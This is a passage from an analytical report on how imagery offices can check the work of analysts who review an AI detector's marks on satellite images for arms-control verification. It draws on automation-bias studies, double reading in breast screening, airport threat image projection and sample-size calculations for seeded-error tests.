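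The hidden-object calculation suggests that a second sensor could be valuable. If radar revealed half of the objects that the analyst overlooks in optical images, the share found would rise from 52% to 76%, slightly more than the 74% for an analyst without a detector. Under triage review, it would rise from zero to 50%.

That gain depends on the office not ordering radar images only to confirm the detector's marks, because it would then order none for an object the detector never marks. Some checks would have to follow a schedule or focus on places where a state could most easily hide something. The office also needs to establish where the radar images came from, since the experiment with radar experts shows that they can be faked convincingly.

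Older images provide another check, because a forged image has to be consistent with them. A missile silo takes more than a month to build, so an image of a finished silo is suspicious if last month's image shows untouched desert. Comparing images can also reveal physical concealment, since a new cover is a change. Viktor Stoyanov of Space42, a company that operates radar satellites, says in *The future of Earth observation* that algorithms comparing each new image with past ones consistently catch changes that the eye misses. He has a commercial interest in that claim, and such algorithms can fail. They also won't detect a cover that was already there in the oldest image.

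An office should keep its own archive for these comparisons. People exposed several of the fakes from the Iran war by comparing them with Google Earth, and the open-source researcher Henk van Ess objected to Google's tool because it produced fakes inside the same service people use to check pictures.

### Silos under inflatable domes

The discovery of China's new missile silos shows how people can find a concealed site by combining sources. Korda says his colleague Hans Kristensen found a short video of a military exercise in Chinese state media. Kristensen matched features in the video with commercial satellite images and located a previously unidentified missile training area of 1,000 square kilometres. It contained new types of silos under construction, covered by inflatable domes like those that protect tennis courts in winter. The domes kept out the desert weather and hid the silos from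 satellites.

Once researchers knew what the domes were for, they could use them to find more silos. Within a month, Korda and others had identified three more fields this way, with room for the 320 silos, and US Strategic Command soon confirmed the discoveries. A detector trained on uncovered silos might well have missed all of these sites. Training one on domes could have helped with the later search, but only after someone had worked out that the domes were worth looking for.

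China may not have tried very hard to hide the silos, since the domes had another purpose and its own media published the video. The case therefore can't show how often analysts would find sites that a country tried harder to hide, and nobody can count the sites that remain hidden.

Kristensen's method also required him to search satellite images that no detector had selected. Under Pierson's machine-first rule, an analyst in his position would have had to justify that search with little more than a short video.

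## Second reviews and tests of the human check

Offices usually guard against one person's errors by having a second person check the work. Watson and Sides report in *Check Mate* that high-hazard industries widely use two-person and independent checks, and trust them despite a lack of supporting evidence. Gastelum and colleagues also rely on senior analysts and other colleagues to dismiss false alarms, but their experiments had no second reviewer and so did not test this.

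### Two people with one aid

*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) compared two-person crews with individuals using the same automated aid. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the experiment in detail. The participants were 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. On a simulated flight display, the pilot used a joystick to keep a moving target centred and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a point on the map. In pairs, a co-pilot helped watch the display while solving multiplication problems.

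The aid announced most of the events that needed a response, but it failed to announce six and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. On average, they still missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a co-pilot made no significant difference to either number.

If two people had each independently overlooked 31% of the unannounced events, both would have overlooked only about 10% of them, or an average of 0.6 out of six. A study of this size would very probably have detected an improvement that large, though it could have missed a small one. A parallel NASA study with professional pilots also found these errors in two-person crews, but it had no solo pilots for comparison.

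The students faced a harder situation than the one Gastelum and colleagues describe. The co-pilot was busy and had seconds to notice a problem, while a senior analyst who receives a doubtful mark has time and a specific question to answer. But an analyst asks for help only when in doubt. If analysts accept wrong marks as readily as the students followed wrong instructions, they will never ask a colleague about many false alarms. To catch these, an office would have to send every accepted mark to a second reviewer.

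People may also put in less effort when someone else shares the responsibility. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), participants monitored an automated system alone or with a partner while doing other tasks. Those who had a partner and expected only a team result each made fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer of the automation's failures than people working alone, and the two partners together did no better than one person. When partners expected feedback on their individual performance, each monitored about as well as people working alone, and the pairs did better than one person.

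*Lean back or lean in?* (2023) summarises an experiment by Cymek and Manzey that is closer to the way an imagery office works. Two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the first person made almost no errors, the second checked less often over time and missed more of the remaining defects than someone working alone. A reviewer who follows an excellent analyst could develop the same habit. Recording each reviewer's results separately and telling reviewers how they did seems a simple precaution.

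### Why two readers can make the same mistake

Two readers are independent if one reader's failure to find a target doesn't change the chance that the other will find it. Readers who see the same detector marks are unlikely to be independent, because the marks draw both to the same places and both may assume that unmarked areas are empty. A faint target is also hard for both to see, whether or not the detector marks it.

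In the letter-search figures, analysts find 52% of unmarked targets with a detector and 74% of targets without one.

| Second reviewer | Share of the detector's misses that at least one person finds |
|---|---|
| None | 52% |
| Sees the marks and overlooks exactly the same targets | 52% |
| Sees the marks but errs independently | 77% |
| Sees no marks and errs independently | 88% |

A real second reviewer would probably fall between these extremes. The figures support giving the second reviewer the image without the detector's marks or the first analyst's report. This is feasible only where an office has few images, as is having analysts search before they see the marks.

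Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, studied 1,119,191 women in English breast screening whose mammograms each had two readers. For some women, the software hid the first reader's decision from the second. At a woman's first screening, when the first reader recommended further tests, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time with the decision visible and 69.8% with it hidden. When the first reader found nothing, the second reader recommended further tests for about 2.3% of women either way.

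A visible opinion thus made readers more likely to repeat a positive finding, but there was no sign that it stopped them from adding one. For an imagery office, this would mainly weaken the protection against false alarms that Gastelum and colleagues count on. The effect was modest, and hiding the decision made no clear difference to how many cancers the screening centres found. The centres also chose their own procedures, so other differences between them may have affected the results.

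*Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* found that readers in the British service agreed more often when the more experienced one went first, but it found no harm to the service's results. A senior analyst's review of a junior's findings is therefore probably a more independent check than the reverse, so Gastelum and colleagues are right to put the junior first.

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* gives the most direct figures on whether a second reader dismisses false alarms. Its four second readers, who saw boxes drawn by an AI system or another radiologist, overturned 193 of the 394 false alarms (49%). They found the cancer in 20 of the 52 readings where the first reader had missed it (38%). They also rejected 13 of 316 correct findings. They corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms on large harmless calcifications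 but only 21% of those on benign masses.

In the example of 100,000 tiles, analysts at the higher threshold passed on about 110 false alarms along with the nine real sites. A second reviewer who did as well as these radiologists would leave about 56 false alarms. That reduction is useful, but far too small to justify assuming that colleagues will deal with the false alarms. Nearly four in ten of the women in the study had cancer, and one of the researchers worked for the company that makes the AI, so the study's percentages are a rough guide at best. The second readers corrected more errors when they knew whether a person or the AI had made the first reading, so an office should at least label the source of each mark.

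Two analysts who both see the detector's output are not independent, even if one analyst's report is hidden from the other. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, for example, describes a reader study in which the second reader did not see the first reader's decision, but both saw the same AI score and marks.

### One reader or two in Swedish breast screening

A large Swedish trial, MASAI, shows that an office can sometimes skip second readings without doing worse. Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues (2026) report its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, published in *The Lancet*. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read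 those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also highlighted suspicious findings, The ASCO Post reports.

| | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that screening missed and that appeared within about two years, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of known cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
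| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AusDoc headline overstates the trial's result. The rate of later cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial did not establish a reduction. It did show, with reasonable confidence, that the rate was no more than 20% higher, the limit the researchers had set in advance.

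Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% and screening found 29% more cancers. If workload means the number of readings, there were about 1.12 readings per woman instead of two, so only about one woman in eight had a second reader.

The trial is good evidence for the division of work it tested, but not for triage review, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram, including those the AI scored as low-risk. A second radiologist read the images with the highest scores, where the AI was most likely to have highlighted something already. A treaty office mainly worried about misses would also need second readings of some low-scoring images, especially in conditions where the detector is weak. A state hiding launchers might also deliberately try to get a low score, which is not a risk in breast screening.

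MASAI could also count many of its misses, because overlooked cancers were found later. Even so, the table works out to about 8.0 known cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.7 in the group without AI. Random assignment should have made the true rates nearly equal, so some cancers in the group without AI had probably not yet been found. Two readers without AI may therefore have missed more than the 73.8% suggests. An imagery office learns of far fewer of its misses, so if it counts only those, it will overestimate its performance by much more.

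### Fictitious threats in airport baggage

An office can avoid this problem by planting errors it already knows about. Airports have long used a similar method called threat image projection. Software inserts a prerecorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a real passenger's bag. The security screener learns at once whether they caught it, and the system records the result. At many airports, European Union rules require screeners who fall below a minimum score to retrain and pass a test before they resume work.

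Screeners typically catch 80% to 90% of these fictitious threats, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). The researchers asked 51 professional screeners from a European airport to rate 600 such images. The screeners judged that 24% had visible flaws, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. They considered 26% unrealistic, for instance because no terrorist would put a gun on top of a small purse. About a third of the images had at least one of these problems.

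In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), the same researchers then tested whether the flaws inflate the scores. They had 83 screeners from a large European airport search images with and without the fictitious threats. Threats that lay at an odd angle to the other items were easier to find. But only about one image in six had this flaw, and the researchers estimate that removing it would raise the airport's miss rate from 11.7% to 12.8%.

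Easy bags distorted the scores more than flawed images did. When Riz à Porta and colleagues excluded threats in nearly empty bags, the detection rate was about ten percentage points lower. They conclude that the recorded scores overestimate how often screeners would catch real threats, because a terrorist would probably choose a cluttered bag. An imagery office would likewise overestimate its analysts' detection rate if it placed its test launchers on open concrete, where they are easy to see.

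### Seeding errors in satellite work

A seeded error in imagery work is a known detector error that the office deliberately places in an analyst's work. The office can create one without altering the image. To seed a miss, it takes an image of a known launcher and removes the detector's mark. To seed a false alarm, it puts a mark on a harmless object. Both methods avoid the flaws of threats pasted into airport scans and keep the supplier's digital signature on the image valid.

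Seeded misses may still be too easy. A launcher that the detector originally marked was probably clearer than the ones it misses. The office should therefore include any real misses it has learned about from other sources, along with targets that the detector nearly missed. Analysts might also recognise an archived image of a site they cover. Images of similar sites elsewhere would avoid this, but analysts would then lack the local knowledge that helps them in real work.

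Someone other than the analyst has to keep the list of seeded errors, and the software should reveal each one as soon as the analyst submits a judgement. Otherwise an analyst's report on a seeded launcher could end up in a real assessment of a state.

Seeding also makes errors seem more common than they are. In the earlier example, about one unmarked image in 5,000 hid a launcher. If the office seeds a miss in one unmarked image in 100, analysts will come across 50 seeded launchers for every real one. Because of the prevalence effect, they will probably find a larger share of the launchers than they would without the seeding. Airports regard this as a benefit, since the fictitious threats keep screeners alert. But if the office seeds images for only a month, the result is weak evidence of how well analysts search during the rest of the year.

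### How many seeded errors are enough

A small test can make analysts look better than they are. If an analyst catches 80% of the detector's errors and the office plants five errors as a test, the analyst has about a one-in-three chance of catching them all.

Suppose an office wants to know how many seeded errors it needs to show that its analysts catch at least 95% of errors. If their true catch rate were exactly 95%, their chance of catching all of *n* seeded errors would be 0.95^*n*. For 59 errors this is 4.8%, and it is smaller for any lower catch rate. So if the analysts catch all 59, the office can say with 95% confidence that they catch at least 95% of errors. If they miss one, the office needs a total of 93 seeded errors to make the same claim.

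| Catch rate to demonstrate, with 95% confidence | Seeded errors needed if analysts catch all | Seeded errors needed if they overlook one |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 5 | 8 |
| At least 80% | 14 | 22 |
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 |

These numbers hold only if each seeded error is a separate test and is as hard to catch as a real one. An office that used 59 images of the same launcher on the same concrete would learn only how well its analysts find that launcher.

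Analysts in most offices will probably overlook some seeded misses, given how many misses the letter-search participants overlooked. If analysts found 31 of 59 seeded misses, the estimated detection rate would be 53%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 40% to 65%. The office could conclude from this that it has a problem, but it could not determine whether a new screen design had improved the rate by five points.

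The office also needs many more seeded errors if it wants separate results for each kind of object or each analyst. Testing 59 misses and 59 false alarms for each of five kinds of object takes 590 seeded errors, about a fifth of the number of images the IAEA buys in a year. Testing every analyst separately would multiply that total by the number of analysts. A small unit would have to pool its analysts' results, spread the test over several years or settle for demonstrating a lower rate.

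### Re-reading unmarked images

Seeded errors test the analyst, but under triage review no analyst opens the images that the detector leaves unmarked. To learn what those images contain, an office has to have people search a sample of them.

If one unmarked image in 10,000 hides a target, the chance that a random sample of *n* images includes at least one is

1 − 0.9999^*n*

The chance that the sample includes at least one target reaches 95% at about 30,000 images. At two minutes an image, searching them takes 1,000 hours. Auditors can also miss targets that are in the sample. If they find 74% of them, as unaided participants did in the letter search, they need about 40,500 images for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

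The formula also assumes a very large archive. In the example of 100,000 tiles, the detector marked nine of the ten sites, which left one site among about 99,000 unmarked tiles. A random sample of 30,000 unmarked tiles would have a 30% chance of including it. For a 95% chance, people would have to search 95% of the unmarked tiles, so the detector would have saved them almost no work.

A smaller audit that finds nothing is weak reassurance. If people search 3,000 random tiles perfectly and find no site, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000 (at 95% confidence). Among 99,000 tiles, that could mean up to 99 missed sites. An inspectorate that reports a clean audit should also report how many missed sites it can't rule out.

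The office can find more missed targets in an audit by choosing images where misses are more likely, such as those with candidates just below the detection threshold, scenes under snow or trees, and areas near roads that could carry a launcher. If one in 10,000 unmarked images contains a missed target, and a tenth of the images contain half of those targets, the rate in that tenth is one in 2,000. A sample of about 6,000 images from that tenth then has a 95% chance of including at least one missed target. Some of the sample should still be random because the office may be wrong about where misses occur.

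Running the detector on images of known targets and counting how many it marks takes much less work. If it marks all 59 varied launchers under trees, the office can be 95% confident that it marks at least 95% of such launchers. This result applies only to the kinds of concealment in the test images, so the office would still need some people to search unmarked images for anything it hasn't thought to test.

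### What an office should record

Offices need to record catch rates for misses and false alarms separately, because a change that improves one may leave the other unchanged. In Skitka and colleagues' experiment, students who learned about the typical errors people make with automated aids followed an average of 2.59 of the aid's six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training, but they noticed no more of the events the aid failed to announce. An office that combined the two rates would see an improvement but might not notice that its analysts were overlooking as many launchers as before.

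For each seeded error and each audited image, the office should record:

- whether it tested a miss or a false alarm, and whether the analyst caught it
- the kind of object, the type of sensor and conditions such as snow or tree cover
- how long the analyst spent on the image, and which parts they viewed at full resolution
- whether the analyst could see the detector's marks or a colleague's opinion
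- the version of the detector and its threshold

A test that measures how often analysts reject the AI's false alarms should also record how often they reject its correct marks. Otherwise, an analyst who dismissed every mark would get a perfect score.

Records that name individuals can encourage analysts to focus on their scores, and they might learn to spot the seeded images or warn each other about them. But the study of redundant monitoring found that partners helped only when each expected individual feedback, so removing names altogether also has a drawback. One compromise is to give analysts their own results for practice and use only pooled results to judge the office.

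### When checking has become a formality

An inadequate check is easiest to spot when the viewing time is very short. If an analyst closes a large unmarked scene before the software could have displayed all of it at full resolution, they can't have searched it fully. A long viewing time is much weaker evidence that they searched it well. In *Lean back or lean in?*, 42 students looked for defects in pictures of circuit boards, either alone or after a robot had marked the defects it found. They saw the boards through a small movable window, so the researchers knew where they had looked. Both groups uncovered almost all of each board and said they had tried hard. But students working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of the five defects it had missed, compared with 4.2 for those working alone.

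A second reviewer who almost never disagrees about ambiguous objects is probably approving reports without examining the images. In English breast screening, when the first reader recommended further tests, second readers disagreed 39% of the time if they couldn't see that decision and 33% of the time if they could. Imagery offices will have different rates. An office can test a reviewer by slipping a few reports with known errors into their work.

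The share of the detector's marks that analysts accept should also roughly match the share that tests show to be correct. If tests show that one mark in five is wrong and analysts accept 99% of all marks, they let most of the false alarms through.

Seeded misses provide the clearest test of whether analysts look beyond the detector's marks. If a detector marks 90% of targets, an analyst who accepts every mark and never searches will report that 90%, which can look like good work, but will find none of the seeded misses. If an office's catch rate for seeded misses is close to zero, its analysts' approval of unmarked images adds almost nothing to the detector's output.
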